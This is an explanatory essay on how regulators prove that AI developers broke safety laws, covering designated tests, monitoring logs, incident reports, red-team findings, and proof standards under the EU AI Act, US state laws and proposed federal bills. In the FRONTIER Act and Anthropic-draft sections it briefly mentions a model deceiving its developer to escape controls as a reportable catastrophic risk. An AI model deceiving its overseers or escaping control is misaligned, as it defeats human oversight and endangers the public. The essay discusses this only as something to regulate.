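# Proving That an AI Developer Broke Safety Rules: Designated Tests, Monitoring Data, Incident Reports and Red-Team Findings

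## What has to be proved and what can prove it

Several governments have passed laws that set safety requirements for artificial intelligence (AI). Such a law won't have much effect unless someone, usually a regulator but sometimes a prosecutor or a person suing over harm, can prove that a developer broke it. People disagree about what evidence should count. Some would accept only the result of a test named in advance. Others would let the enforcer use any relevant and reliable evidence, including the developer's own records of how its system behaves, accounts of accidents, and failures that testers provoked on purpose. Still others take positions in between. Much the same dispute arose in US air-pollution law long before it arose for AI.

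In an invented case, a company offers a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. The law allows the model at most 1 harmful answer per 10,000 requests in a hazardous category, such as requests about making toxic chemicals. It also names a test in which a tester gives the model 5,000 prompts from the category, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful answers. The company runs the test and the model passes. Some months after release, employees reading samples of real conversations find harmful answers more often than the limit allows. A regulator who learns of this has a passed test and records that conflict with it.

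The numbers are made up, and current AI laws rarely set such limits. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, collected 136 provisions on AI evaluation from outside the United States and China. The great majority name a kind of test but no threshold, benchmark or condition for failing. A Chinese national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is closer to the invented rule. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, a tester under that standard samples 300 questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them. This allows up to 15 failures, a far looser limit than the invented one.

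### Outcome duties and process duties

What the enforcer has to prove depends on what the law demands. An outcome duty, such as the limit of 1 in 10,000, governs how a model behaves or how much risk it poses. A process duty requires the developer to do something, such as run an evaluation, report an incident, or follow a safety framework (the developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly distinguishes "substantive" rules on what developers may do from "process" rules on how they do it. It compares the first to banning a food ingredient and the second to requiring nutrition facts on the label.

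A breach of a process duty is often easier to prove than a breach of a duty about how a system behaves. If the law tells the company to run a test before release, the enforcer needs dates and documents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the EU's AI Act on this point, arguing that compliance with detailed procedures tends to become box-ticking, with each step either done or not done. Some breaches of process duties are harder to prove, because deciding whether an evaluation was adequate can take as much expert argument as any question about behaviour.

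The wording of the duty also determines which facts matter, which lawyers call the material facts. If the invented law required only a pass before release, the company would have complied and the conversation records would be irrelevant. If the law limits harmful answers in use, the rate of harmful answers is the material fact and the test result is one piece of evidence about it. A legislature could also define the limit by the test, so that meeting the "1 in 10,000" limit would mean only passing the test. The invented law contains a limit and a test but doesn't say how they relate, and the competing positions give different answers to that question.

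### Four kinds of evidence

A designated test is an evaluation that a law, regulator or standard names in advance as the way to determine compliance. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), which is sceptical of the idea, compares such tests to crash tests for cars, as standardised experiments that regulators rely on before a product reaches the public. The tester sees how the model responds to a chosen set of inputs under controlled conditions, which are the same for every developer if the rule fixes them. Developers often run the tests themselves. Of the 136 provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party to do the assessment, with some offering a choice.

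Monitoring data are records of how a model behaves in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two reasons for collecting them. Controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions, and a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. The developer, or the business that offers the model to users, normally produces these records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how larger monitoring systems work. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screen requests and answers as they pass. Slower and more thorough classifiers then analyse the flagged conversations, other monitors go through the accumulated logs at intervals, and human operators check the alerts.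 A flag shows only how a classifier sorted the text, so somebody has to read the conversation to know whether the classifier was right.

Because the company holds the logs, the enforcer may have trouble getting them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists court disputes over whether a party kept or deleted its output logs and old model versions. It also lists cases in which a party answered demands for evidence with the developer's own validation studies.

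An incident report is an account of a particular harmful or dangerous event, from the developer, a victim or a third party. Definitions differ on whether harm must have occurred. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the EU's legal definition, which rests mainly on harm already done, with that of the AI Incident Database, a public collection that also includes near misses. A report usually describes one event after the fact, and it exists only if somebody noticed the event and chose to report it. But people notice things that software does not. In a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Production incidents are a broader class than harmful answers, so the figure may not apply to a case like the invented one.

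A red-team finding is a failure found by people or programs deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers all do red-teaming. As Schwab and colleagues note, red-teaming is distinguished by its adversarial method, not the property it measures, so the same exercise can concern safety or security. It tests whether a failure is possible under adversarial pressure, but does not directly measure how often ordinary users encounter that failure.

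These kinds of evidence partly overlap. A designated test can include hostile prompts, and a red team's finding can later appear in an incident report. A test is designated if a rule named it beforehand, whatever prompts it uses.

### Three jobs for evidence

Evidence can start an investigation, support other proof, or prove a violation alone. In the invented case, a user might send the regulator a screenshot of a harmful answer, which could justify demanding the company's logs. The screenshot may then support the logs by confirming that a conversation the classifier flagged contained dangerous instructions. Proving the violation with the screenshot alone would be much harder, because the law in this case allows an occasional harmful answer and limits only the rate.

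Whether incident reports should count as evidence depends on what they are used for. A person can accept complaints as grounds for an inquiry and still refuse to fine a company on complaints alone. Some reporting schemes are designed for the less demanding use, prompting an inquiry. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no consensus on whether an AI incident report should contain enough information to establish causes or merely identify events worth investigating. The European Commission's template initially asks only for the likely cause and leaves the definitive one to a final report.

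What a piece of evidence can prove depends on the duty, too. Suppose the law also requires the company to report serious incidents within fifteen days, and the regulator finds a dated internal account of one that the company never reported. That account could come close to proving a breach of the reporting duty by itself, but it would establish very little about the rate of harmful answers.

### Admissibility, weight and sufficiency

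Courts separate three easily confused questions about evidence. Admissibility is whether the fact-finder (the judge, jury or official who decides disputed facts) may consider an item. Weight, or probative value, is how strongly the item tends to prove or disprove a disputed fact. Sufficiency is whether all the evidence together is enough to support a finding.

US federal courts set a low bar for admitting evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), an item is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Relevant evidence is admissible unless some other rule excludes it, though a judge may keep it out if, for example, the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. The official note uses the saying "A brick is not a wall" to explain that one item need not prove the whole case. Even after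 evidence is admitted, a jury may give it no weight. The law course handout *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence* gives the example of a jury that completely disregards an eyewitness's testimony because it thinks the witness is lying.

One common way to express the weight of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* illustrates it with blood found at a crime scene that matches the accused's type. If the accused left the blood, a match is certain. If half the suspect population has that type, an innocent person would match with probability 0.5, and the ratio is 2 to 1. If only a quarter has it, the ratio is 4 to 1 and the match carries more weight. Likewise, the weight of a clean test result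 depends on how much more likely a compliant model is to produce one than a model over the limit. For most evidence nobody has these figures, so the fact-finder has to judge the weight without them.

A rule that only the designated test can prove a violation would work as an exclusionary rule, because it would stop other relevant evidence from proving one. Legal theorists have long disagreed about such rules. Jeremy Bentham wanted courts to hear all relevant evidence unless it was superfluous or would cause too much delay, expense or vexation. Frederick Schauer has replied that fact-finders reason imperfectly, so a fixed rule may produce fewer mistakes overall than case-by-case judgment, even though it sometimes excludes good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bentham's critics think he undervalued procedural fairness and trusted officials too much, and that Schauer's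 argument depends on an assumption about error rates that lacks strong empirical support.

### Who must prove it, and how surely

The burden of proof settles which side must prove the disputed fact, and so which side loses when the evidence runs out. It normally lies with the party making the accusation. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, show what this means for AI by treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. They write g(f) for the amount by which a system f exceeds a requirement, so that the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. In the invented case, g(f) is the model's true rate of harmful answers minus 1/10,000. The auditor then picks a starting assumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it:

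- If the auditor presumes compliance, g(f) ≤ 0, the regulator needs evidence to overturn that presumption, and the developer has little reason to hand any over.
- If the auditor presumes non-compliance, g(f) > 0, the developer carries the burden and has every reason to produce records.

Failing to reject the starting assumption does not confirm it, so an auditor who presumes compliance and finds nothing wrong has not proved that the model complies. Cen and Alur find this problem in New York City's law on hiring software, where the city's rules call for a "statistically significant" bias audit without naming the assumption the audit should reject. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is fair, more data will never legitimately produce a significant result.

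Several scholars would move the burden of proof to developers, for instance by requiring a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives the common reasoning that developers know more about their models than regulators do and should bear the risk of failing to show compliance. Who carries the burden can decide many cases. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents, of which 219 fell under the EU's data-protection law. In 92.2% of those 219, the public record contained too little information to determine whether anyone had complied. On that record alone, whoever carried the burden would lose nearly every time. A regulator with power to demand documents would presumably see more than the public does.

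The standard of proof is how sure the fact-finder must be. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that its purpose is to convey how much confidence society thinks a fact-finder should have in a given type of case. In ordinary civil cases, the claim must be more likely true than not, which as a number means a probability above 0.5. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts decline to quantify that standard, though writers often assume 0.9 or 0.95 for discussion. The United States also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for special cases.

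John Kaplan derived thresholds of proof from the harm done by mistaken verdicts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If A is the harm of letting a guilty party off and C is the harm of condemning an innocent one, the fact-finder should find against the accused when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + A/C). The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.9 if condemning the innocent is nine times worse.

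The legal limit, the standard of proof and a statistician's significance level are three different things. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the model. "More likely than not" describes how sure the fact-finder must be that the model exceeds that limit. A significance level caps how often a testing procedure would wrongly find a compliant system in breach, which is not the probability that a particular developer is in breach.

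High probability may not be enough either. In a well-known puzzle, a bus injures someone in the dark, and the only evidence about its owner is that the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses in town. That puts the probability that the bus was theirs well above 0.5, yet most lawyers would not hold the company liable. One explanation is that the company would run 75% of the buses whether or not one of them caused the accident. A sample of the invented chatbot's own conversations is better evidence, because the fact in dispute is itself a rate, and the sample would tend to look different if the model were within the limit. The same problem arises when the statistics come from somewhere else, such as the failure rates of other companies' models.

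## What evidence current AI laws let enforcers use

None of the main EU and US laws on the most capable AI models makes a single test the only proof of a violation. The laws mostly impose process duties, and ordinary documents can often prove a breach. The laws differ more in how much evidence the enforcer can obtain and what it must show before it can stop a model that may be dangerous.

### The European Union: from a request for information to a fine

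The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Companies that develop these models and put them on the market, which the Act calls "providers", must meet documentation and transparency requirements. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

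The duty to mitigate is the closest the AI Act comes to an outcome duty, but the Act sets no numerical limit for it. In the invented chatbot case, where the chatbot passed its test but its conversation records were worrying, a regulator acting under the Act would need to show more than a rate above 1 in 10,000. It would have to show that the provider had assessed or mitigated a systemic risk inadequately, and the records would be one piece of evidence for that.

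The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, whose powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. A case would normally begin with a request under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must describe evaluation results and any red-teaming, so one request can obtain both test scores and red-team findings. "Further information" is broad enough to cover monitoring logs. According to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' commentary, each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that builds products on a model may also complain about the model's provider, and a well-supported complaint can give the Commission the facts it needs to open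 an inquiry.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In a compliance case, the Commission therefore relies on documents first and testing second, while a designated-test rule would reverse that order. Article 92 does not specify a benchmark or a pass mark.

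Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The Act requires an official evaluation for this remedy, but the Commission can prove an infringement without one. A provider may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

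Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's substantive rules, ignoring an information request or giving a misleading reply, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to carry out a measure. A provider therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by withholding evidence. Since developers hold most of the relevant records, this may matter more in practice than any rule about how to weigh those records.

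The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but other accounts say 24 August, which seems more likely because the 29th was a Saturday. Some requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the companies that received these, though its Executive Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks about compliance. Information requests come before any formal proceedings and do not allege a violation. But the subjects of the safety requests suggest that the Office regards monitoring and outside evaluation as relevant to whether a provider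 is complying.

### How the Commission can test a model and hear the provider

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, details the procedure for requesting access to a model. The Commission must specify the technical means and the time limit. Access may extend to the source code, the computers that host the model, and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Evaluators may be given as much access as the provider's own employees, or more. With the weights, they could, for example, alter the model to see what it can do without its safeguards, which they could not do by putting questions to a public chatbot. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

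The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train later versions of its model on them or work out what the Commission suspected. However, disabling the logs leaves the provider without its own record of what the testers did, so it will have to rely largely on the Commission's file if it wants to dispute the results.

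Outside experts may run the evaluation for the Commission. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider under evaluation may object to the choice of expert. These rules affect the weight of the evidence as well as the fairness of the process, because a court would have good reason to discount findings from an expert with a stake in the outcome.

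In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, which means only that the evidence supports one at first look. No particular test is required first. Evidence that a model is dangerous would not be enough if the provider appeared to have met all its duties.

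A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus supporting annexes. The Commission may ignore late submissions. After receiving the findings, the provider can request access to the file and get every document cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see unredacted documents under confidentiality terms, although the Commission may withhold some in exceptional circumstances. The Commission's internal documents stay closed, except that it may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The technical experts' access could be decisive in a dispute over an evaluation, since they would need the prompts, settings and answers to find mistakes.

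The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if it continues, from the day it stops. Each request for information or model access restarts the period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. Closing a case does not certify that the provider complied. The Commission may reopen a closed case if its decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

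### What the Commission may use as proof

Neither the AI Act nor the 2026 regulation lists the kinds of evidence that can support a fine, so a general principle of EU law applies. Under the free (or "unfettered") evaluation of evidence, no rule fixes in advance which kinds of evidence count or how much weight each carries, and the decision-maker judges each item by its reliability. The Court of Justice applied this principle in *Dalmine v Commission* (2007), a case about a steel-tube cartel. The company objected that the Commission had relied on a document from an anonymous source, but the court rejected the objection and treated reliability as the only relevant criterion for evaluating the document.

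By the same reasoning, the Commission could rely on an internal red-team report from an anonymous employee, though doubts about its origin would reduce its weight. A passed benchmark would be evidence for the provider, but the Commission could still use evidence against the provider. However, EU law protects the rights of the defence, so the Commission cannot base a finding on documents that the provider had no chance to answer.

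Free evaluation governs what evidence the Commission may use, but the Commission still has to prove the infringement. In competition cases, which follow a similar procedure, the courts require sufficiently precise and consistent evidence and give the company the benefit of any remaining doubt. No court has yet reviewed a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but judges would probably start from those cases. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase such a fine.

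Article 14(5) of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, explicitly lets market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products already on sale, use any information, document, finding, statement or intelligence as evidence in their investigations, whatever its format. The AI Act applies that regulation to finished AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. For general-purpose models, the Act expressly adopts only the regulation's procedural rights for companies, so the evidence clause does not directly govern a case against a provider over its model.

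The evidence clause and the general principle can both apply to a single company. According to Mondaq, the AI Office also oversees AI systems built by the same provider as the underlying model. If a company sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the clause would cover an investigation of the chatbot, and the principle would cover an investigation of the model. The result should be much the same, because both let the authority consider logs, complaints and test results together, though neither specifies how much evidence is enough.

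### What standards and the Code of Practice prove

A designated test could still enter EU law through a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity" with the duties that the standard covers. If a standard named a test and a pass mark, the Commission would need other evidence to overcome the presumption in favour of a provider that passed. The presumption would not help a provider accused of failing to report an incident if the standard it followed covered only evaluation methods.

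Providers may rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company may decline to sign without breaking the Act, but it must then show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission must still prove an infringement before it can impose a fine, and it takes account of the provider's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount.

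### State laws in the United States

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share core priorities. It describes an emerging consensus centred on publishing and implementing safety frameworks.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, violates the law if it

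- fails to publish or send in a required document,
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its framework,
- fails to report a critical safety incident, or
- fails to follow its own published framework.

Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The Attorney General must prove the violation, and the default standard is the balance of probabilities. The ordinary rules of evidence would apply. SB 53 doesn't limit how often a model may give harmful answers and prescribes no test, so a rate like the one in the invented case would matter mainly if the company had promised in its framework to stay below it.

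SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. A report to the Office needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These details establish when the developer reported and what it admitted, but they may reveal little about the cause. Members of the public can also file reports. The Attorney General may receive reports from employees and has general powers to subpoena documents in an investigation. SB 53 does not require an independent audit.

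One provision does allow a single standard to settle a question of compliance. If California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, a developer may declare that it will follow the federal rule. Meeting that rule then counts as compliance with the state's reporting duty, and failing to meet it counts as a violation. The provision covers only how the developer reports incidents, not how its model behaves.

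New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from The Paypers, a payments news site. The state's Attorney General can sue developers that fail to file reports or make false statements, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit gives the state evidence that the developer did not write, even if the auditor relied on the developer's records.

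### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The leading proposal in the House is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. As introduced, the bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as a company's revenue and spending on AI grow.

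A "large" developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party to audit its compliance every year. The auditor would have timely access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. Its report would have to state whether the developer substantially complied and describe any material deviations. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy and keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The report would be an obvious starting point for an Attorney General trying to prove that a developer didn't follow its framework. A violation could cost up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a separate violation.

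A developer would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident has occurred. To prove that a report was late, the enforcer would have to show what the company knew and when, most naturally through internal messages and monitoring alerts. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk, but not deception in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. A red team could therefore find alarming deception that the developer need not report as this kind of incident, though the finding would still be evidence of what the developer knew about the model.

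"Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed independent verification organisation. At least every six months, this verifier would report on whether the developer's framework, monitoring and other precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Department of Commerce would approve or reject. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute".

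After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate, and its opinion goes to the government with the developer's response. This would produce a detailed record of known weaknesses. But the penalties in this part of the bill cover only failing to hire a verifier, denying it access, failing to file responses and misrepresenting material facts. The government could not fine a developer simply by proving that it missed the bill's outcome standard, the acceptable level of mitigation. Fathom sees a related weakness and wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

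The list of penalised provisions also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general receive reports, which imposes no duty on developers, but omits the next subsection, which requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, but that would help little if a company had already deleted the records.

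### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable, material, and either present or impending. It must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Secretary would not have to prove that the developer had violated anything, whereas the EU's interim measures require at least a prima facie infringement.

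The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Unless the danger left no time, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing it. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could request a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order".

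The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending government contractors and define it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission occurred. If courts borrowed that definition, the Secretary would need less than proof on the balance of probabilities. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, would run the hearing, so the department would be judging its own case at this stage.

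A final order requires a written finding that gives its factual basis and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the department must apply them to the model before making the finding. This requirement is the closest thing in the bill to a designated test, but the bill does not make the result decisive or exclude other evidence, and the Secretary could issue a provisional order without applying the methods. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

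Developers could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges check whether the Secretary had a reasoned basis in the evidence and do not decide for themselves how dangerous the model is. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

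These provisions may change. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists referral to House committees on the day of introduction as the latest action. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan instead began revising the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. If the House does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

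The revision also affects which evidence rules would apply. The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this targeted. Trahan changed this in an outline of 19 November so that more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

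### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

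Anthropic's draft differs most from the FRONTIER Act in how the government could stop a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop one. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and damage figures, but it lets the Secretary act first and leaves the developer to go to court later.

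A judge's involvement protects developers from a weak or politically motivated order. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* recounts that the draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, a few months after export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its own. Involving a judge also slows enforcement. Evidence of an impending catastrophe is likely to be incomplete, perhaps a few red-team results and an unexplained incident, and a court hearing gives the developer an early chance to exploit the gaps. Critics quoted by Stanciuc argue that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop.

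They also object to the evaluators, who would register with the department but need no licence. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, a clean report would be weak evidence. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Bullock still called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

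The table compares the laws and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Main violations | Who must prove what | Main evidence available | Exclusive test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Inadequate documentation, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting or security; obstructing an inquiry | Commission proves infringement; prima facie finding for interim measures | Documents, logs, incident and red-team records, direct testing with access to weights | No; following a harmonised standard creates a presumption |
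| California SB 53 (in force) | Missing documents or reports, false statements, departure from own framework | Attorney General, on the balance of probabilities | Published documents, incident and employee reports, subpoenaed records | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Missing reports, false statements | Attorney General | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
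| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Breach of transparency, reporting or audit duties | State enforcer | Published frameworks, annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Breach of framework, audit, reporting or verification duties | Attorney General proves violations; Secretary shows "adequate evidence" of imminent risk for an emergency order | Annual audits, verifiers' six-monthly reports, incident reports within 72 hours | No; the department must apply its own published methods before a final order |
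| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Breach of testing, publication or reporting duties | Commerce Department must show a court imminent catastrophic risk to stop a model | Evaluators' reviews, developers' incident reports | No |

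## The case for designated tests as the only proof

People who want the designated test to be the only proof argue that a limit is incomplete until someone says how to measure it. A limit of "at most 1 harmful answer per 10,000 requests" leaves open which requests count, who decides that an answer is harmful, and over what period to count. Two careful people could settle those questions differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. On this view, the test completes the law, so an enforcer who relies on other evidence is applying a different law.

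They also argue that a developer should be able to check its compliance before the regulator does. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a case about car safety standards, the majority on the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit worried that without defined test procedures, a manufacturer could not expect the government's results to match its own.

In US air-pollution law, regulated companies and their lawyers were the main defenders of designated tests as the only proof of a violation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attaches a reference test to many emission limits. The companies held that they complied if they passed the test when it was due and ran their pollution controls properly in between. EPA held that a plant had to stay within the limit continuously, and in 1997 it adopted a credible-evidence rule over the companies' objections. Van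 Cleve and Holman (1997), in *Promise and Reality in the Enforcement of the Amended Clean Air Act*, concluded that the two sides disagreed about what "compliance" meant.

### Fair notice

US courts will not let an agency punish a company for breaking a rule whose meaning the company could not have worked out. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this principle in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). General Electric had distilled a solvent contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, to reuse the solvent, and had then burned the remaining waste. EPA read its regulations as forbidding the distillation and fined the company $25,000. The court found EPA's reading permissible but threw out the fine, because a company reading the regulations in good faith could not have identified with "ascertainable certainty" what EPA expected.

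The fair notice principle has limited EPA's enforcement. Mintz (2016) complained in *Development of New EPA Regulations in an Era of Scarcity* that courts had rejected too many new EPA regulations for lack of fair notice, and that ambiguous wording also weakened the agency's position in settlement talks.

Companies told EPA that fair warning applied to evidence as well as rules, so it had to list every type of information that could count against them. They were especially worried about the compliance certificates their officials had to sign. An official could simply check the test result before signing if only the reference test counted, but would need the company to "go through every file drawer" if anything might count. A developer covered by California's SB 53 could make a similar complaint, because that law penalises materially false statements about compliance with a safety framework.

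EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) answered that fair notice concerns the standard a company must meet, not the evidence that may prove a breach. Likewise, someone accused of breaking a contract does not receive a list of the admissible documents in advance. *General Electric* supports this answer because the parties disputed whether the regulations allowed distillation, not how EPA could prove that the company had done it. For the certificates, EPA said that a company did not have to search out every document but could not ignore obvious evidence of a violation.

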